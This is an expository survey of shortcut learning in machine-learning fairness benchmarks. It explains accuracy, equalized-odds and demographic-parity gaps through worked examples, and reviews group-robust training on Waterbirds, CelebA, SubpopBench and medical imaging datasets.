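# Shortcut learning and spurious subgroup correlations in fairness benchmarks

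## How a fairness score can reward a shortcut

A fairness benchmark is a dataset with a scoring rule that compares how well a machine-learning model works for different groups of people. The dataset pairs each input, such as a chest X-ray, a census record or a question in plain English, with a correct answer, called the label. It also records a sensitive attribute for each person, such as sex, race or age, which defines the groups to compare. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare models and to test whether methods intended to make models fairer do so.

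A subgroup is a set of people who share one value of a sensitive attribute, such as women or patients over 65. Often a label, such as the presence of an illness, is more common in one subgroup than in another. With such a subgroup correlation, a model can reach a correct answer either by detecting the illness or by detecting the subgroup and predicting its most likely label. Some fairness scores do not distinguish between these two methods, and they can rank a model that relies on the subgroup above one that detects the illness.

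### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its usual name and illustrates it with a small neural network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other positions, because it had learned to classify them by position instead of shape.

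The new pictures with the old layout are a same-distribution test, meaning that the test data come from the same source as the training data, usually because someone has split one dataset at random. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels all pass this test, the last because the moons were smaller than the stars. Only a shifted test, whose correlations, appearance or labelling differ from those of the training data, can distinguish the three rules.

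A shortcut is a rule that predicts well in the available data but fails when an incidental correlation changes. That correlation is spurious, meaning that it links a feature to the label in one dataset but is not part of the task itself.

Shortcut learning is much older than neural networks. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) describe Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the questioner's facial expressions. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. Several research communities have since studied the same problem under different names, a few of which appear in the title of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026).

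In fairness benchmarks, the shortcut of most concern is the subgroup itself. A model can use this shortcut even when the subgroup attribute is deleted from its input, because it can infer the attribute from other information. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool at Amazon that learned from past human decisions and came to prefer men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the tool could infer gender from the names of all-women colleges. *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) points out that models can also detect age, sex and race in medical scans.

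### Three ways to measure a gap

Y is the label (1 for ill, 0 for well), Ŷ is the model's prediction, and A is the sensitive attribute, which equals a for members of subgroup A and b for members of subgroup B. Attribute and label together divide everyone into four cells, the ill and the well in each subgroup. Many papers, including the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024), call each cell a "group". Here, "subgroup" means everyone with the same attribute value, whatever their label.

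Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, define three gaps between subgroups, each of which is zero when the model meets the corresponding standard of fairness:

- The accuracy gap is |acc(a) − acc(b)|, where acc(a) = P(Ŷ = Y | A = a) is the share of correct predictions in subgroup A.
- The equalized odds gap is the larger of |TPR(a) − TPR(b)| and |FPR(a) − FPR(b)|. The true-positive rate, TPR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), is the share of ill people whom the model calls ill. The false-positive rate, FPR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), is the share of well people whom it calls ill.
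- The demographic parity gap is |pos(a) − pos(b)|, where pos(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of people in subgroup A whom the model calls ill, rightly or wrongly.

Equalized odds is the standard most closely connected to shortcuts. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed it to let a model use any feature that predicts Y directly but not use A as a stand-in for Y. They also objected to demographic parity because it rules out even a perfect model whenever the label is more common in one subgroup.

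### Two models and one leaderboard

Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 people from subgroup A, of whom 800 are ill, and 1,000 from subgroup B, of whom 200 are ill. Model S uses only the subgroup, and labels everyone in A ill and everyone in B healthy. Model G uses a real but imperfect sign of the illness, and is right 75% of the time for both ill and healthy people in each subgroup.

| | Model S | Model G |
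|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in A / in B | 80% / 80% | 75% / 75% |
| Accuracy gap | 0 | 0 |
| True-positive rate in A / in B | 100% / 0% | 75% / 75% |
| False-positive rate in A / in B | 100% / 0% | 25% / 25% |
| Equalized odds gap | 100 points | 0 |
| Share called ill in A / in B | 100% / 0% | 65% / 35% |
| Demographic parity gap | 100 points | 30 points |

A leaderboard that combines accuracy with the accuracy gap ranks S first because S is five points more accurate than G in both subgroups and has an accuracy gap of zero. Yet S misses all 200 ill people in subgroup B, while G detects 150 of them.

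*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) presents NH-Fair, a benchmark with roughly this kind of leaderboard, built from seven image datasets. It starts from a carefully tuned baseline model, looks for models that beat the baseline's accuracy in both subgroups, and picks the one with the smallest accuracy gap. This is a sensible way to try to stop a method from achieving equality by making the model worse for everybody. But if G were the baseline, S would land in the zone the paper labels "optimal". The paper also defines equalized odds and demographic parity, so the weakness is in the selection rule rather than a lack of other measures.

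Computing the true-positive and false-positive rates separately for each subgroup, a practice called disaggregated evaluation, reveals the problem with S. Across the whole benchmark, S correctly classifies 800 of the 1,000 ill people and 800 of the 1,000 well ones, so its pooled rates look as good as its accuracy and hide the problem. Accuracy in the worst cell also separates the models, at 0% for S and 75% for G, and some benchmarks use it as their main score.

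Demographic parity ranks the two models in the right order here, but G has a gap of 30 points even though it uses no shortcut. A perfect model would have a gap of 60 points, because it would classify 80% of A and 20% of B as ill. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that a model that satisfies equalized odds never has a larger demographic parity gap than the perfect model. So when illness really is more common in one subgroup, a demographic parity gap is no evidence of a shortcut, and a gap of zero would be a reason to investigate the model further.

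### Why training tends to find S

S is crude, but it is the most accurate rule available on this benchmark, even for a model that can see both the subgroup and the sign that G uses. Of the people in A who lack the sign, 200 are ill and 150 are well, so it is more accurate to call them ill. The numbers are reversed for people in B who have the sign, so it is more accurate to call them well. The sign therefore never changes the best prediction, and the most accurate rule is S. Ordinary training, which minimizes average error with no fairness measure, pushes a model towards S.

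*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) describes the same mechanism in terms of calibration. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people who receive a score of 0.7 turn out to be ill. Ordinary training tends to calibrate a model within each group separately. If illness is far more common in one group, the model therefore has to raise that group's scores above what the image alone would support.

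Kina and Petersen trained networks to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays. They grouped patients by whether they had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. In the training images, 75% of patients with the condition had a drain, and 75% of those without it did not. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random well one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 0.995 on test images where drain and illness always went together. On images where they never went together, it scored 0.23, much worse than guessing. The test set had only 100 images, though ten repeated runs gave nearly the same figures.

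Without changing the network, Kina and Petersen rescaled its scores separately for patients with and without a drain, as if the condition were equally common in both groups. The rescaled scores had an AUROC of 0.73 on both kinds of test image. The network had learned real signs of illness, but its original scores obscured them by also reflecting how common the condition was in each group.

The *Reproducibility study* found that when the correlation was strong, models relied heavily on the incidental feature and had poor accuracy in the cells where it was misleading. Weakening the correlation tended to improve their average performance across cells.

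### Changing the test data

Now keep both models as they are and change how many people in each subgroup are ill.

| Share ill in A / in B | Accuracy of S in A / in B | Accuracy gap of S | Accuracy of G in A / in B | Demographic parity gap of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% (original) | 80% / 80% | 0 | 75% / 75% | 30 points |
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0 | 75% / 75% | 0 |
| 50% / 20% | 50% / 80% | 30 points | 75% / 75% | 15 points |
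| 20% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 0 | 75% / 75% | 30 points |

When half of each subgroup is ill, S is no better than a coin toss, but its accuracy gap is still zero. When the link is fully reversed, S is wrong four times out of five, and the gap is again zero. A gap appears only in the uneven case, where illness becomes less common in A but stays as common as before in B. A shifted test can therefore miss the shortcut if the accuracy gap is its only fairness measure. Detecting the shortcut also requires checking the level of accuracy and how far it fell.

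In *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023) measure the link between label and attribute with the ordinary correlation coefficient. They call a difference in this coefficient between training and deployment data a correlation shift. The coefficient is 0.6 in the original benchmark, 0 when half of each subgroup is ill, about 0.31 in the lopsided case and −0.6 in the reversed one.

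Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, ran a real version of this exercise with chest X-rays, pneumonia and sex. They dropped healthy women from the training data until women made up 90% of the pneumonia patients and men 90% of the healthy ones. Pneumonia affected 30% of all patients, so about 79% of the women and under 5% of the men had it. They then built six test sets in which the 90% figure ranged from 10% to 95%. Of the four models they compared, a network with no fairness constraint had the best AUROC when the test data matched the training data, but its performance deteriorated quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened and then reversed.

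### The identity behind the numbers

The tables follow from one line of algebra. Let q be the share of a subgroup who are ill. A correct prediction is either an ill person whom the model calls ill or a well person whom it calls well. Ill people make up a share q of the subgroup, and the model gets a fraction TPR of them right. Well people make up the remaining 1 − q, and the model gets a fraction TNR of them right, where TNR, the true-negative rate, is 1 − FPR. Adding the two gives

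accuracy = q × TPR + (1 − q) × TNR.

The formula is familiar in medical testing, where TPR and TNR are called sensitivity and specificity. In *Mind your prevalence!*, Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024) derive it for models that predict the effects of chemicals. They show the risk of forgetting it with a made-up example in which a model is worse at recognizing both positives and negatives on a second test set than on the first, yet its accuracy rises because positives make up 90% of one set and 60% of the other.

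In subgroup A, model S has a true-positive rate of 1 and a true-negative rate of 0, so its accuracy is q(a), the share of A who are ill. In subgroup B the rates are reversed, so its accuracy is 1 − q(b). The accuracy gap is therefore |q(a) + q(b) − 1|, which is zero whenever the two shares add up to 100%, as they do in every row of the last table except the lopsided one. S scored zero on the leaderboard because the shares in the benchmark happened to add up this way, not because of how it treats people in either subgroup.

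For model G both rates are 0.75, so its accuracy is 0.75 whatever the value of q. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* notes that when a test's sensitivity and specificity are equal, its accuracy equals that shared value at every prevalence (here, q).

The accuracy gap can be zero for a pure shortcut such as G, but it can also be large for a model that uses no shortcut. Model H correctly classifies 90% of the ill and 60% of the well in both subgroups. On the original benchmark it is 84% accurate in A and 66% accurate in B, a gap of 18 points, although it ignores the subgroup. Zhao and colleagues give a general formula for the accuracy gap of a model that satisfies equalized odds, which is the difference in prevalence times the absolute difference between the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate. For H that is 0.6 × |0.4 − 0.1| = 0.18.

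The share of people whom a model calls ill follows a similar formula, pos = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR, so the demographic parity gap of G moved between 0 and 30 points although G itself did not change. When only prevalence changes, accuracy, the accuracy gap and the demographic parity gap can all change. The true-positive and false-positive rates within each subgroup stay the same, and so do the equalized odds gap, the accuracy in each cell and balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and TNR). Balanced accuracy belongs beside ordinary accuracy in any disaggregated evaluation, because for S it is 50% in each subgroup even on the original benchmark. The difference between the subgroups is still zero, but a model with 50% balanced accuracy would not be ranked first on a leaderboard.

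All of this assumes that the only change is in how common illness is. If illness also looks different in the new patients, or their doctors label it differently, the rates within each subgroup can change too.

Makar and D'Amour use the identity to argue for equalized odds. Overall error is a weighted average of the error rates in the four cells, and a change in the subgroup correlation changes only the weights. If a model has the same error rate for ill people in both subgroups, and the same error rate for well people in both, its overall error stays the same when the correlation changes, as long as illness remains as common overall and shows up in the images as it did before. Requiring equalized odds generally lowers accuracy on the original data, because the best possible predictor there does not in general satisfy it. In the example, choosing G over S lowers accuracy by five points, which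 is a poor reason to choose S unless one is sure that the 80/20 split will hold wherever the model is used.

### When the attribute belongs in the answer

In medicine, using a sensitive attribute can be good practice rather than a shortcut. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) observe in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* that breast cancer is more common in women, pattern baldness in men and melanoma in people with lighter skin, and that a model that ignores such facts may diagnose less well.

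Yet the same fact can support a rule like model S. A model that predicted no man has breast cancer would be right about nearly all men but would miss every man who has it. Brown and colleagues warn that shortcuts harm such atypical patients. Their working definition therefore counts an effect of the attribute as a shortcut if it harms fairness without considerably improving performance, and they let the user decide what is considerable.

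Hardt and colleagues proved that no fairness measure computed only from the label, the sensitive attribute and the score can reliably distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate predictor. They constructed two situations, which one can picture as loan decisions. In the first, the best score combines an applicant's financial record with the sensitive attribute, or with a proxy for it such as the language the applicant speaks at home. That looks like profiling. In the second, the best score is the applicant's wealth, which predicts repayment directly and happens to differ between subgroups. The statistical relationship between label, attribute and score is identical in both situations, so any such measure, including all three gaps above, must rate both scores the same. A large equalized odds gap is a good reason to suspect a shortcut, but confirming it requires knowing what the features mean.

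The word "spurious" has the same difficulty. In statistics it describes a correlation that is not causal, which is too broad for this purpose. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights. Both depend on the moon and neither causes the other, but the brightness of the night still helps predict the tide. They reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. Far more called a correlation spurious because it would not generalize to new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80), or would not be used by a human (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

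These reasons do not always apply together. Sex is relevant to breast cancer, doctors use it, and the link holds across hospitals, so the only remaining objection is the harm to men who have the disease. By contrast, if women with pneumonia are common at a hospital only because of which patients other clinics send there, sex is not relevant to the diagnosis and the link would probably disappear at another hospital. Steinmann and colleagues call this second kind of correlation sampling-induced, and they call correlations that also exist outside the dataset world-induced. They do not consider every world-induced correlation acceptable to use. For example, water behind a bird is a spurious cue if the task is to identify the kind of bird, but a relevant one if the task is to identify the habitat.

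Whoever builds the benchmark must therefore make this judgment and specify both the task and where the model is supposed to work. Bell and Wang found that papers rarely specify where. Papers call for correlations that generalize without naming the relevant populations, though no correlation holds in every conceivable population. For models S and G, the missing information is whether the model might be used at a clinic where 80% of subgroup A are not ill.

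## Waterbirds and CelebA: scoring a model by its worst group

Much of the research on shortcuts relies on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. In Waterbirds, models have to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background. In CelebA, they have to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the shortcut is the person's sex. Researchers usually rank models on both datasets by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where the model does worst.

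### The pictures and their cells

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training data, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land.

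CelebA is an older and much larger collection of celebrity photographs, labelled for features such as hair colour, smiling and sex. Sagawa and colleagues turned it into a test for shortcut learning by choosing hair colour as the label and sex as the attribute.

| Cell | Training images | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
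| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Dark-haired woman | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| Dark-haired man | about 67,000 | 41% |
| Blond woman | about 23,000 | 14% |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% |

The Waterbirds test set of 5,794 images has a different distribution from the training set, with half of each type of bird on water and half on land. Sagawa and colleagues could arrange this because they made the images themselves. The CelebA test set of 19,962 images has the same distribution as its training set, so blond men are about as rare in it and the score for that group is noisy.

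### What the average leaves out

A model that used only the background would be the Waterbirds equivalent of model S. It would classify 95% of the training images correctly, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero because it would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

Real networks are less extreme. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but its accuracy in the worst cell was only 60.0% and 41.1%. For Waterbirds, they weighted each cell by its share of the training data to estimate average accuracy on a test set with the same distribution. With those weights, a 40% error rate among waterbirds on land lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

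A high worst-group accuracy also limits how unfair a model can be in other respects. With two labels and two subgroups, the four cell accuracies are the true-positive and true-negative rates of each subgroup. If the lowest is 90%, the equalized odds gap cannot exceed 10 points. Overall accuracy also cannot fall below 90% when the sizes of the cells change, as long as the images within each cell stay similar.

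A model can also score low without using a shortcut. In CelebA's training data, about 98% of men and 76% of women have dark hair, so the most accurate rule based on sex alone is to call everybody dark-haired. That rule is right 85% of the time but wrong about every blond person. A network may therefore do badly on blond men both because blond hair is uncommon overall and because it is especially uncommon among men. The network's accuracy on blond women helps separate these two explanations.

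### How group-robust training reweights the cells

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the correct labels. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, to which 56 waterbirds on land contribute very little. The group-robust training that Sagawa and colleagues studied, called group DRO, minimizes the loss in the worst cell instead. It requires a cell label for every training image, and it works as follows:

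1. Give every cell the same weight, which is 25% when there are four.
2. Draw an image from one of the cells and compute the network's loss on it.
3. Multiply that cell's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a chosen step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce its loss on the image, in proportion to the cell's new weight.
5. Repeat with another image.

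Suppose the loss is 0.1 in three cells and 2.0 in the fourth, and η is 0.5. After one image from each cell, the fourth cell's weight rises from 25% to 46%, and the others fall to 18% each. Training now gives the most weight to the cell where the network does worst, until its loss there comes down.

Group-robust training alone did little for CelebA, where worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. A large network can memorize its training images, including the rare ones, which brings its training loss close to zero in every cell. There is then no worst cell left to emphasize, even though the network still fails on new images of blond men. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent memorization by stopping training early or penalizing large weights. With a strong penalty, group-robust training raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Ordinary training with the same penalty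 gave 21.3% and 37.8%, because a network that cannot memorize the rare cells fits the common ones at their expense.

A further adjustment adds C/√n to each cell's loss, where n is the number of training images in the cell and C is a constant. The addition is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, which compensates for the tendency to memorize small cells. After tuning all these settings, Sagawa and colleagues obtained the following accuracies:

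| Training method | Waterbirds: average / worst cell | CelebA: average / worst cell |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% / 63.7% | 94.9% / 47.8% |
| Equal sampling from each cell | 95.1% / 88.0% | 92.9% / 83.3% |
| Group-robust | 93.5% / 91.4% | 92.9% / 88.9% |

Sampling the cells equally produced most of the gain on both datasets. The changing weights mattered more in a third task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" served as the shortcut. Equal sampling scored 64.8% in the worst cell on this task, slightly below ordinary training, while group-robust training scored 77.7%.

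Sagawa and colleagues also trained on CelebA without the sex labels. They instead used a related lipstick label and four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses, which divided the data into 64 cells. Worst-group accuracy over the original four cells was 78.9%, so an imperfect stand-in for the attribute preserved most of the benefit.

### Which problems the methods solve

Waterbirds and CelebA each have a strong spurious correlation, but groups can be at a disadvantage for other reasons. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SubpopBench to compare these reasons. It reports results from over 10,000 models, trained with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical records.

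Their analysis splits an image into core features, such as the shape of the bird, and attributes, such as the background. Bayes' rule then gives

P(label | image) = [P(core | label) / P(core)] × [P(attribute | label, core) / P(attribute | core)] × P(label).

The three factors represent the evidence from the core features, the influence of the attribute and how common the label is. For a bird on water whose shape is too blurred to be informative, the core factor is 1. Water is behind 95% of waterbirds but only 26% of all birds, so the attribute factor is about 3.7. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training data. Multiplying the three factors gives 85%, so the background alone raises the probability of the waterbird label from 23% to 85%.

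Besides spurious correlation, Yang and colleagues distinguish three ways in which training data can mislead a model:

- Attribute imbalance: some values of the attribute are rare in training.
- Class imbalance: some labels are rare in training.
- Attribute generalization: the test data contain attribute values that are absent from training.

A dataset can have several of these problems at once. CelebA combines a spurious correlation with class imbalance, and Waterbirds has attribute imbalance as well.

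When no attribute labels were available, the algorithms consistently improved worst-group accuracy on datasets where spurious correlation or class imbalance was the main problem. They helped little with attribute imbalance, and attribute generalization often got worse.

To find out why, Yang and colleagues separated each network into the part that extracts features and the final classifier that combines them. Balancing the data for the classifier alone raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance. It had no effect under attribute imbalance and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points under attribute generalization. A network trained normally on Waterbirds apparently learns what waterbirds look like, but its classifier relies too much on the background. Rebalancing the classifier's data cannot help if the network never learned the features needed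 to classify a rare group.

SubpopBench also exposed a weakness of worst-group accuracy. On several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a label's predictions that are correct. This can happen in CelebA because the training data contains far more dark-haired men than blond men. A model that is right 90% of the time in every cell would recognize about 1,250 of the blond men, but it would also call about 6,700 dark-haired men blond. Fewer than one in six of the men it called blond would be blond.

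### More than one shortcut

Waterbirds has two classes and one known shortcut, which its makers have labelled. Its validation set, which researchers use to choose a model's settings, is balanced. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a validation set would normally be as skewed as the training data, which would make choosing those settings harder.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears against a background and beside a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both are mismatched in only 0.25% of the images.

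Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 97.6%. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were. Li and colleagues then applied group-robust training with labels for the background but not for the object. The drop from a misleading background shrank to 4.2 points, but the drop from a misleading object grew to 26.9. Labels for the object alone had the opposite effect. Three other methods that use shortcut labels produced the same pattern.

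The dataset's design suggests an explanation. Balancing the backgrounds makes them useless for predicting the type of car, but the object still matches the type 95% of the time, so it becomes the easiest cue left.

Worst-group accuracy would have been a poor guide here. When Li and colleagues used only the background labels, accuracy rose from 29.3% to 39.5% on images where both cues misled, but fell from 86.5% to 69.1% on images where only the object misled. They therefore reported the loss in accuracy from each shortcut separately. Group-robust training with labels for both shortcuts reduced reliance on both, but someone must first identify the shortcuts. Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on ImageNet associated watermarks with cardboard boxes. Adding a watermark to the test images lowered accuracy by an average of 10.7 points across the models they tested.

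### Slower shortcuts and more cells

Several methods try to work without attribute labels. They first train a model briefly, then treat its mistakes as likely members of the rare cells and give those images more weight. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how well this should work. If the background matches the label 95% of the time and the first model follows the background 98% of the time, images from the rare cells make up 72% of its mistakes, against 5% of the data. This share depends heavily on how often the first model follows the background. If it does so 80% of the time, the same formula gives only 17%.

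*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) tested this weakness with SpuCoSun, a dataset with four kinds of scene, each usually paired with a particular category of object. In the easy version, every category contains one kind of object, such as golf balls. In the hard version, it contains three, so a network takes longer to learn the shortcut. Two of the three methods that infer the cells did worse on the hard version. One of them, JTT, fell from 63.5% to 55.8% in worst-group accuracy. The third method, EIIL, scored 64.4% on the easy version and 65.9% on the hard one.

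Datasets with more cells also had larger gaps between average and worst-group accuracy. Averaged over all the methods, the gap was at most 5 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, which have four cells each, about 10 points on two datasets with eight cells, and 18 points on SpuCoSun, which has 16. Joshi and colleagues point out that these datasets differ in other ways too, so the number of cells may not be the only cause.

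Their results also make the early gains look smaller. With settings chosen for worst-group accuracy, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.1% on Waterbirds and 78.7% on CelebA, far above the 2019 figures. However, its average accuracy on CelebA was only 83.4%. Equal sampling from each cell beat group-robust training on all five datasets except CelebA. A comparison between methods can therefore depend as much on tuning as on the methods.

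### Do the benchmarks agree?

If these benchmarks all measured resistance to shortcuts, they should favour the same methods. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published SubpopBench scores and found that the benchmarks often favour different methods. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. DFR, which retrains the final classifier on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++, an image dataset with 60 classes. But in the main SubpopBench comparison, where no attribute labels were available, DFR was the best method on both datasets.

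Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training must do worse in some cells than in others, different methods must get different scores, and the benchmark must agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones. To judge similarity, they estimate how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

K = log [P(labels in the worst cell | reweighted model) / P(labels in the worst cell | ordinary model)].

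The reweighted model is the same network trained with more weight on small cells. If it predicts the worst cell much better than the ordinary model, K is high and the correlation is a large part of the problem. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, and both datasets met all three requirements. ImageNetBG, which varies the backgrounds of ordinary objects, met none of them, and the sentence-pair task failed the requirement to agree with similar benchmarks.

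Bell and colleagues advise choosing the method that performs best on the benchmark whose K is closest to that of one's own data, rather than the method with the best average across all benchmarks. Computing K requires attribute labels, so this advice does not help when the shortcut is unknown.

### The benchmarks in 2026

Both datasets are still in use. Garg and colleagues used them to test a network that sorts images into easy and hard branches without attribute labels. The network put 82% of landbirds pictured on water and 73% of blond men into hard branches. For comparison, they list scores from earlier papers, in which DFR does better than group-robust training on Waterbirds (92.1% to 90.7%) but worse on CelebA (86.9% to 89.3%). The ranking of two leading methods can therefore depend on which of the two standard benchmarks is used.

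Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, used Waterbirds, CelebA and three medical datasets to study which parts of an image a network uses as a shortcut. They compared the regions that influenced the network's predictions with those that influenced two other networks, one trained to predict the attribute and one trained on balanced data. Within a single dataset they found several recurring patterns with different error rates, which a single summary for the whole dataset would have hidden.

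The *Reproducibility study* used less data than the older tests. It used CelebA but not Waterbirds, and cut the data to 800 training and 200 validation images. The smallest cells had eight training images and two validation images, too few to choose a model's settings reliably. Many methods also depended on cell labels, and an automated tool for finding the cells had difficulty with complex features such as sex.

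The most consistent method in that study was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which one of the study's two authors had helped devise. The method alters images until the model changes its prediction, and a person or a reliable model then checks whether the true label has changed too. If only the shortcut has changed, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label. This can add examples to a rare group without labels for the shortcut attribute.

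### From birds to people

Waterbirds can show whether a training method stops a network from relying on a known cue, because the link between bird and background is artificial and nobody needs the background to identify the bird. Researchers can rarely be this sure that a cue is spurious in a dataset about people.

Subgroups of people can differ in how common a condition is (prevalence), how it looks (presentation) and how others label it (annotation). Waterbirds reproduces only the difference in prevalence. A gull looks the same in front of a forest as in front of the sea, and its species determines its label in both. A high score on Waterbirds is therefore no evidence that a method would help with an illness that looks different in women or that doctors overlook more often in women.

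CelebA does contain people, but recognizing blond hair has little practical importance, and the *Reproducibility study* notes that some of the dataset's labels are inconsistent or wrong. Bell and colleagues object that the dataset treats gender as binary and has an outside annotator assign it, which could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. Although CelebA passed their statistical tests, they argue that researchers should not use it as a benchmark.

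They also tested a problem closer to real unfairness, using Dollar Street, a dataset of photographs of household objects from around the world. Earlier research had found that image models do worse on the photographs from non-Western regions. The dataset's K was low, so spurious correlation did not seem to be the main difficulty. Choosing the method that did best on the closest benchmark gave 59.3% accuracy in the worst region, only slightly above the 58.7% from choosing the method that did best on average. If a network fails to recognize a stove because its training data contained few stoves of that kind, training it to ignore the background will not help much.

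## Medical images with bias added on purpose: why the test data must differ from the training data

Waterbirds reproduces only a difference in prevalence. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) deliberately added differences in prevalence, presentation and annotation to medical images. They compared ordinary training with attribute-removal training, which tries to remove information about the sensitive attribute from a model's internal features. They also proved that, under an idealized assumption, attribute removal cannot be useful without a drawback when the test data match the training data.

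### Three aims, three benchmarks

Jones and colleagues sort research on group fairness by its aim:

- **Equal rates.** Each subgroup should have the same share of positive predictions, for example, or the same true-positive rate. The benchmark measures the gap between subgroups, and a random split of the data is enough.
- **Best performance on the same distribution.** Every subgroup should get the most accurate predictions possible, for patients like those in the training data. The benchmark is again a random split, but it reports performance in each subgroup. Any bias in the training data is also in the test data, so a model gains by learning it.
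- **Generalizing to unbiased data.** The model learns from biased data but has to work where the bias is absent. This calls for a shifted test with the bias removed, and the score is again performance in each subgroup.

The choice of benchmark can change which model ranks first. On the original 80/20 data, model S, which uses the subgroup shortcut, is more accurate than model G, which uses the real sign of illness. When half of each subgroup is ill, G is more accurate. If models are ranked only by their equalized odds gap, G ties with a model that labels everyone healthy.

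Researchers first used attribute-removal training to achieve equal rates, and later applied it to the other two aims. Jones and colleagues ask whether it is useful for those two aims.

### Levelling down

A benchmark that scores only the gap between subgroups can give a model a better score when it gets worse. If a model detects 90% of ill patients in one subgroup and 80% in the other, lowering both figures to 70% closes the gap. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, which means achieving equality by making every group worse off or by bringing the better-off groups down to the level of the worst.

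Their example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers could move uncertain Black patients from low risk to high risk, which would catch more cancers but also cause more false alarms. If a gap remained, they could close it by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk, which would miss more cancers among white patients without helping Black patients. Methods that maximize accuracy while enforcing equality tend to make both changes, because altering uncertain predictions reduces accuracy only slightly in either group.

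*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) found a more extreme version in image networks. On CelebA, a stronger penalty on the gap in true-positive rates narrowed the gap but lowered accuracy in the worst-off group. As with group-robust training, the penalty has little to correct once a large network has memorized its training images. Random guessing satisfies equalized odds, so a method can still narrow the gap on new images by making the network worse for everyone. The paper recommends reporting accuracy in the worst-off group, which would expose this.

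### What counts as unbiased data

Jones and colleagues divide an image into disease features, which the illness causes, and attribute features, which the sensitive attribute causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the lesion is a disease feature and the pigmentation of the skin is an attribute feature. A dataset is unbiased if

P(label | disease features) = P(label | disease features, attribute features).

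In other words, for anyone who already knows the disease features, the attribute features are no further help in predicting the label.

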